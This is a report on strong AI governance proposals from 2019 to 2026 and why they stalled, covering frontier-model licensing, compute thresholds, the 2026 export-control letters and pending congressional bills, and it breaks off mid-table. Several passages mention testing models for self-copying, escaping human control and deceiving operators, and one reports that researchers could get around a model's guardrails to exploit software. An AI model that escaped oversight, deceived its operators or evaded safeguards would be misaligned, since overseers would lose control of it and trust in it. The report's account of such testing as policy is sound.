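# AI governance proposals that failed to win adoption, 2019 to 2026

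## What counts as a proposal, an adoption and a failure

Between 2019 and 2026, think tanks, nonprofit groups and researchers working with them proposed several strong measures for governing advanced artificial intelligence. Most would have stopped companies from building or releasing certain AI systems, either outright or until stated conditions were met. As of 4 December 2026, no government appears to have made any of these measures binding law as proposed. Some legislatures enacted weaker versions, companies adopted one measure and later dropped it, and members of the US Congress have revived several in new bills.

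Six proposals make up most of this history. Several concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time.

- Under a licensing law, a developer would need a regulator's approval before it trained or released a frontier model.
- An international agency would set and check safety standards for advanced AI, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.
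- Under a compute treaty, states would forbid anyone to train a model with more than an agreed amount of computation.
- A conditional pause commits a developer to stop training or deployment if a stated danger appears before the matching safeguards exist.
- Strict liability would make a developer pay for catastrophic harm whether or not it had been careless.
- Red lines would prohibit certain AI uses or behaviours outright, whatever their benefits.

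### The political course, 2019 to 2026

Few groups asked for measures this strong between 2019 and 2022. Interest rose sharply in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models that year, EU negotiators hurried to fit generative AI into their AI Act, and governments met in Britain for an AI Safety Summit. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. From late 2024 the politics turned against regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an unusually demanding state bill, in September 2024. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select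 committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. His administration also began discouraging state AI laws. Demand for stronger rules returned in 2026. CSIS traces the administration's renewed concern to April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

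### Who originates an idea and who advocates it

A think tank researches public policy and argues for particular policies. Most think tanks are outside government and rely on donations, though many also accept government grants. They publish papers and sometimes draft legislation, which officials, companies, journalists and campaigners use. Policy nonprofits do much the same work, often with more campaigning and less research. Much of this work happens years before any legislature debates the subject, while people are still deciding what the problem is and which remedies sound reasonable.

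The label "think-tank proposal" is often only partly accurate, because people from other kinds of institution helped write the proposal. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, for example, has 24 authors from think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution, from universities, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Three of the first six people listed worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to a note under the names, authorship does not imply that the individual or their employer endorses every claim. The paper also treats licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards, alongside a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. So although these people had evidently thought about licensing frontier models by July 2023, the paper is poor evidence that any of their institutions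 wanted it.

Originating an idea and advocating it are separate acts. The originator is the first to set out a measure in usable form, and the evidence is a dated text with names on it. An advocate asks someone with power to adopt the measure, which can be shown by testimony, a campaign or support for a particular bill. For example, OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, whether or not its staff thought of it first.

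Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a later example of how the two roles can overlap. On 30 November 2026 he published an outline for federal legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it included mandatory risk assessments, independent safety tests and government authority to block unsafe models. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended risk assessments and outside scrutiny three years earlier, so Amodei was an advocate for those parts. He may have a better claim to originating others, such as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

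Credit for a finished law is even harder to assign, because the same people are involved at every stage. CSIS cites Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another group on that code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed the bill. Anderljung and colleagues also thank Bommasani for comments on their 2023 paper. Many civil-society groups worked on both the EU code and the US state bills, and some shared funders. A resemblance between a think tank's paper and a later statute is therefore weak evidence that the paper led to the statute.

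### Frontier models and training compute

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They deliberately say "could" because many of the duties they suggest would apply before anyone knew what a given model was able to do. They also concede that the definition is too imprecise for regulation. Lawmakers have mostly relied instead on the amount of computation that went into the model, which they can measure.

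Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Its example is an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, that chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in several US laws and bills, would therefore take about 530,000 such chips a week, or roughly 10,000 of them a year, running constantly at full speed. Specialists confuse the two measures too. A CSIS passage about training thresholds, which count total operations, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second.

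A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Biden's order required developers of models above 10^26 operations to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Some American laws also depend on company size. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, applies its rules to models above 10^26 only if the developer's revenue reached $500 million in the preceding year. The research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, estimates that three models exceeded 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26.

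Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, whereas risk is much harder to measure. But they call compute a crude proxy and generally would not use it to determine which safeguards a developer needs. Better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Improvements made after the main training run can also improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that the criticisms are reasonable but that lawmakers use thresholds anyway, mainly because they make potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

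A threshold gives developers more duties for models above it, while a cap bars them from training such models at all. The same number can serve as either. In the EU, 10^25 operations is a threshold that brings safety duties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would use that number to identify the systems whose development must pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

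### Six outcomes

A proposal has to be specific enough that a reader could check whether a statute contains it. A paper's call to require a licence before release meets that test, but a politician's remark that "we need to do something about AI" is too vague. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats such remarks as typical of Congress until a few months earlier.

Adoption means that a government or a company takes on a proposal, either as a binding rule or as a stated commitment. SB 53 binds developers by law, whereas the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises that leading AI companies signed in May 2024. Because these are very different achievements, any claim of adoption should specify the kind.

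With those terms in place, a proposal can have six outcomes:

- Adopted as proposed. The final text contains the duty its supporters asked for, applies it to the same kind of actor and backs it with comparable enforcement.
- Diluted. The original duty survives in the final text, but in a milder form, for fewer actors or with less enforcement.
- Substituted. The original duty is gone, and the government or company has answered the same demand with a different measure, usually a weaker one.
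- Adopted and later dropped. Two dated texts establish this, one that put the measure into force and one that removed it. Executive Order 14110 and its repeal are a clean case, though the order was not one of the six proposals.
- Never taken up. No government or company has adopted the measure or a substitute for it, and no formal text is still alive. A bill that died in committee belongs here if nothing replaced it.
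- Pending. A formal text is before a body that can still adopt it.

Distinguishing dilution from substitution takes some judgement. In July 2025 the California legislature amended SB 53 to require developers to retain an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final vote. The law as signed only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. Under the test above this is a substitution, because a disclosure rule replaced the duty to hire an evaluator, though it could also be described as dilution. Illinois kept independent evaluation mandatory in its own 2026 law. Since the same idea can have different outcomes in different places, a verdict needs to specify the jurisdiction.

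American politicians release plans at different stages of completion, so this report counts a plan as "pending" only once it has been introduced as a bill. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems, is pending. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in July 2026 and it is with a House committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to make AI companies obtain federal charters is not pending, because she has released a framework but no bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, is not pending either, because it existed only as a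 discussion draft on 4 December.

Even a properly introduced bill may be far from becoming law. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

### Why "failed" needs a date

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act became pending on 23 September 2026, so a list of failed AI proposals drawn up the day before would have missed it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would need the department's approval before public deployment, and the department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human abilities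 across most fields). With this bill, versions of the pause, the licence and the treaty all became pending.

A bill that fails in one session may also return in a later one. Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, cleared a state House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator, and leaves open whether he will bring another such bill in 2027.

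Every verdict in this report is as of 4 December 2026. A proposal "failed" if, on that date, it was not binding law in the form its supporters had asked for. This includes diluted and pending proposals as well as dead ones, and does not imply that the idea was good or bad.

The date needs stating because new proposals are still appearing and pending ones may soon lapse. Hashim and colleagues wrote that same day about two new texts. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects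 the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier model safety. It calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump will still be president. By The Standard's account, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

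## Licensing frontier models by statute, 2023 to 2025

Most products reach the market without anyone's permission, and regulators step in if something goes wrong. A licensing law instead requires the developer to satisfy a regulator first. Governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and in 2023 a number of researchers, senators and company executives wanted them to license frontier models too. None of their proposals became law. The version that two senators introduced in September 2025 kept mandatory testing but gave the regulator no power to refuse a model that did badly.

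### How a licence would work

The 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues contains most of the parts of a licensing system, though it is not a draft statute. These parts are easiest to follow in the order a developer would encounter them.

A licensing law first has to define which models need a licence. If the law covers training as well as release, the definition has to rest on inputs such as data, algorithms and compute, since there is no model to test before training. Anderljung and his co-authors also considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it over time, but they worried that regulators would keep widening the list until it overburdened developers. They did not fully agree on the basic approach, and some would have covered any project that aims to push general AI capabilities beyond what already exists, whether or not it looked dangerous.

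The developer would apply for a licence at one or two points. A deployment licence would cover wide release, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. A development licence would cover training. Waiting until release may be too late, because someone could steal or leak the model before then. Companies also use new models internally and test them with contract workers well before launch, and some may never release a model and instead sell what it helps them invent. Requiring permission to develop a product is less common than requiring permission to sell it, but there are precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

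To get a development licence, an applicant might have to show that it has good security against theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses risks before each new training run. To get a deployment licence, it would have to show that it complies with a set of safety standards. The developer would assess which dangerous capabilities the model has and how reliably the model does what its users and developers intend, and outside experts would check the assessment. The result would put the model in one of the four classes that Anderljung and colleagues sketched, which the table lists with their examples.

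| Assessed risk | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions | Release with no extra restrictions from frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on passing the model to high-risk parties |
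| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also help someone get around them | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and a ban on some applications |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that could create a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

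The white paper names no agency, existing or new, to make these decisions, and lists that choice among the details that policy and legal professionals still have to settle. It is more definite about staffing, and argues that a regulator will find it hard to enforce anything against companies that understand the technology much better than it does.

Some conditions would continue after approval. A developer might have to repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment every three months and before each large update, report incidents, and remain able to withdraw a model at short notice. The regulator could revoke the licence if the developer stopped meeting the standards, as European supervisors can with banks. These measures only work while the developer still controls the model, for example by running it on its own servers, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

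Anderljung and colleagues were not ready to recommend licensing for the models of 2023. They thought it was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. Their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI said that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements". They wanted governments to start developing safety standards and getting regulators better information immediately. Stricter enforcement would have to wait for usable tests and expert staff, since rules written too early could lock in practices that soon went out of date.

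A footnote in the white paper quotes Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, as saying "I think we need a licensing regime". He wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. The footnote also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 per cent.

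### Altman's testimony and the Senate framework

The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman first proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the arrangement with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and Altman agreed.

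Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, agreed with him and wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, though she conceded under questioning that some tools might need a licence. The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

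Altman's request was less definite than it sounded. He gave no threshold, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long while, and not for what models could do at the time. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". A regulator can refuse a licence, but under registration it only learns that a model exists, so Congress could have met the written request without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

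In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law. Its first proposal was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Companies would have needed a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get one, they would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have been subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules.

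This went well beyond what either Altman or the white paper had asked for, because GPT-4 was already on sale. The framework was also less detailed, with no compute threshold, no standard that a model must pass and no procedure for revoking a licence. It uses both "register" and "license" without explaining the difference. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports that a bill would follow, but the senators appear never to have introduced one that included the licence.

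### A model bill without a sponsor

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, wrote the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. According to the center's *Release* (2024), the bill would have required permits for advanced AI and created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, which would also have monitored AI hardware. It would have made developers civilly and criminally liable for violations and given whistleblowers legal protection.

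The agency's emergency powers were among the more controversial parts. Chilson, a critic, had said they would last six months. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Jason Green-Lowe, the centre's executive director, replied that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. That is a real limit, though two months is still a long time for a company that cannot operate.

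The draft had no sponsor in Congress when the Center for AI Policy released it in April 2024, according to a press report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The centre invited congressional offices to use any part of it. A year later it released a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which its *Model Legislation* page introduces by describing the bill's testing requirements. The permit had been one of the most prominent items in 2024, so even a committed advocate of licensing was now leading with a milder requirement.

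### OpenAI's change of position

Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he now called prior government approval of models "disastrous".

Altman was answering a senator who, according to an unofficial transcript on the note-taking site Coconote, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Few executives would defend a policy described that way, and the description was loose, since the EU AI Act does not require a licence for the largest models. From that answer alone, one could argue that Altman had rejected a caricature and might still have accepted a narrow licence for the most powerful systems.

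A second exchange weakens this reading. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to help develop standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Altman replies, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The witnesses from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes. Two years earlier, Altman had wanted the government to write safety standards and test models against them.

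*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a notable shift in posture among the executives, who urged Congress to take a hands-off approach. Altman's reasons for shifting are less clear. A different party was in power, and the senators were asking about competition with China. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi) includes a guess that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The hearing cannot establish whether he had changed his mind or was adapting to a different audience. But he had argued in 2023 that licences would be needed as models became more powerful, and models had become more powerful by 2025.

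The competition argument was nonetheless serious. Anderljung and colleagues had considered the danger that companies would move to countries with looser rules. They proposed applying a country's rules to any model that people there can use, since customers are unlikely to move abroad for a better model. That deals reasonably well with American companies that relocate, but does much less about a Chinese developer that catches up at home while its American rivals wait for a licence.

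### The Risk Evaluation Act

Four months after that hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. The bill is far more precise than their framework. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company would become a covered developer once it took steps to begin the training run. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). A company that did not comply could not deploy its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

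The tests would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons, among other dangers. The developer would then receive a formal report and have no further obligations. The bill sets no pass mark and has no clause that lets the department block a model because of its results, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a system even if the report was alarming.

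Not all descriptions of the bill keep this distinction. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency, although the bill contains none. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says more accurately that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but that mandatory disclosure backed by penalties amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme". It also predicts that the scheme will grow into active regulation. The sponsors plainly intended something similar, since within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements, and develop options for handling superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

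By 2025, the licence had gone from the first item in the senators' plan to a topic for a future report. Even this version had not advanced by June 2026, when LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. Other bills in 2026 again proposed requiring approval before release.

### Objections and replies

Many critics expected large companies to gain control of the licensing system meant to regulate them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a June 2023 essay that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective and would further concentrate the market. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a similar argument about concentrated power the following month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*.

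Anderljung and colleagues, who thank Howard for his feedback on their white paper, mostly concede the danger. Regulators need expertise that companies have, and licensing could leave the most capable systems in the hands of a few approved firms. They suggest making officials wait before they take industry jobs, subsidising small applicants and giving regulators power to act against abuses of market dominance. These measures would help more with officials who hope to work at OpenAI than with officials who have to ask an applicant how its own model works. OpenAI later stopped asking for licences, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it wanted them to shut out competitors, because a company counting on that protection would have had good reason to keep asking.

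Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to license. Under the four-class scheme, a developer that could not rule out severe risks might have to restrict access to the weights for a year, which would prevent it from publishing them. The 2025 Act treats open release as deployment, so the daily fine would apply to it too. Howard thought controls on development would reserve the best models for a small group, and preferred rules on how people use models.

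Supporters of licensing reply that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Their white paper notes that Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023 and that users had posted the weights online within a week. Stanford researchers soon adapted LLaMA to imitate a more capable OpenAI model for less than $600, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original. The episode shows why a regulator would want to act before release, but also how easily control fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expected enforcement to get harder as training became cheaper. Anderljung's group accepts that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how the models are used and prepare defences. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long dangerous capabilities remain expensive to build.

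There was also no agreed test for granting a license. The white paper admitted in 2023 that nobody had a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations, and CSET said of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework that someone would have to define safety and harm before the government could license companies properly. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha of Stanford and colleagues, describes "regulatory misalignment", in which a rule may be badly matched to the harm it is supposed to prevent or may conflict with other things people value. Guha and his colleagues also doubted that regulators had the technical and institutional means to run a licensing system. Daniel Ho, a co-author, has cautioned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update. He also wants developers to report harmful incidents after release, but the 2025 Act has no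 standing system for that.

Marcus had proposed one way around the missing test at the 2023 hearing. The applicant would make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would judge it. This would not require a single agreed test, but it would give the reviewers a great deal of discretion, which adds to the worry about capture. Under the 2025 Act, the government would test models for some years and design the licence from the results. Testing first seems more sensible if the dangerous models are some way off, but if they are close, the government would be collecting data about them while companies released them.

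At the same hearing, Montgomery proposed the alternative of regulating uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. Senator Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud (Hendrix), so it is hard to tell which use the law would cover when the developer releases it.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. With the algorithmic progress that Heim and Koessler describe, a limit fixed at 10^26 operations will miss more and more of the models it was written for. It can also become too strict if society gets better at defending itself. Under the 2025 Act, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That guards against a regulator who keeps expanding the rules, but it also makes every update about as difficult as passing a law. The expert regulator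 in the white paper could react faster but would be harder to restrain. Altman's capability threshold would not go out of date in the same way, but a developer would have to apply for a development licence before training the model, when nobody can measure its capabilities.

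## Government control of model releases in 2026

Congress had still not passed a licensing law in June 2026, when the Trump administration began deciding which frontier models the public could use. It did so through an export-control letter to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Members of both parties soon asked what standard the administration was applying, and by December several had drafted bills that would write the power to block a model into law.

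### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409. It directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that its section on the framework did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

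Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' guardrails. Anyone who did so could use the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the licence requirement.

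Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, even if the published rules would not have required one. Export controls mostly work through those rules, which apply to anyone who exports a listed item. A letter lets officials act quickly against a danger the rules missed, without first writing a new rule for the whole industry. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

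The department cited two sources of authority. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers several parts of the letter new. The Commerce Department had previously tried to control a model's weights, but apparently never the model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The letter treated remote access to a model as an export anyway, while Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over it. The military-intelligence regulation concerns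 specific countries such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered foreign people everywhere. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for their concern.

The export control still allowed Americans to use both models. But Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, and it disabled the models worldwide.

Lutnick partly relaxed the requirement in a second letter on 26 June. It allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but did not exempt Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The wider shutdown apparently ended on 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter.

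### OpenAI's delayed launch and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at their request. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

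OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A small division of the Commerce Department would do much of the testing, and its independence is supposed to be part of its value. In November, however, the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the division's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), noted that the division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

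### The White House Accord

The administration's next measure was also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September, and later met officials to set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

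None of these milestones requires a company to get government approval for a release. The auditor would work for the company, and the White House statement does not mention a penalty for missing a date. The Accord is therefore some evidence for the administration's claim that it prefers voluntary measures. On 4 December the auditor deadline was almost four weeks away, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would meet it.

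### How close this came to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a de facto licensing system. It concedes that no single step created one, but says the steps together amount to licensing because the government was deciding what requirements a model had to meet, who could get early access and when the public could use it.

The administration's answer starts with the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. The letter to Anthropic was a national-security control on foreign access, and OpenAI agreed to a request. Trump also said on 14 September that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), and if he is right, he did not need a licensing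 law.

A licensing law would make it illegal for any developer to release a covered model without approval, whereas in June only Anthropic was under a legal order. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and would have understood a request as a threat. That is plausible, particularly since Altman was openly unhappy about the delay. But OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern or wanted good relations with it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the threat mattered.

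The clearest difference from the licensing plans of 2023 is the lack of published criteria. Those plans had no agreed safety test, but they listed what an applicant would have to show, whereas a developer preparing a new model in summer 2026 could not look up the requirements. In June 2026 four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind its decision, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Quiver's *Liccardo, Bipartisan Lawmakers Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* names the other three as Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Scott Franklin. Five Democratic senators asked the administration similar questions on 4 August, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

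There was no clear route of appeal either. By the end of June, one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A court could rule on that because the letter was a formal decision. OpenAI had received only a request, which gives a court much less to review.

The letter's scope was odd. It applied only to named models from one company, so a rival could release an equally dangerous model. Yet it covered foreign users in every country, whatever they used the models for, and in practice it affected Americans too. A licence based on training compute would have applied to more companies' models while restricting fewer people's access.

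The events of June and July amounted to de facto licensing, if that term means government control over releases without a statute that creates a licence. The evidence for a settled system is weaker, consisting mainly of one order, one request and a framework that no outsider has been able to examine. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before release would formalise the administration's "current approach". Developers were arguably worse off than they would have been under a licensing law, because the government could stop a release without telling them in advance how to avoid that.

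Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model and denies it to the Democrats. It also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. That fight gave the administration a possible motive for punishing the company, but the reported security warning is enough to explain the letter. The think tank acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

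### FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR

Three proposals in Congress would provide some of this. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers above the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Independent organisations would check their work. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license these organisations, but not the developers.

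Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and later a discussion draft. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act came last, in the week of 4 December. The table compares the proposals as of that date.

| | FRONTIER, as introduced | FRONTIER, as revised | SAFE draft | MONITOR |
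|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations with a Commerce Department licence | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
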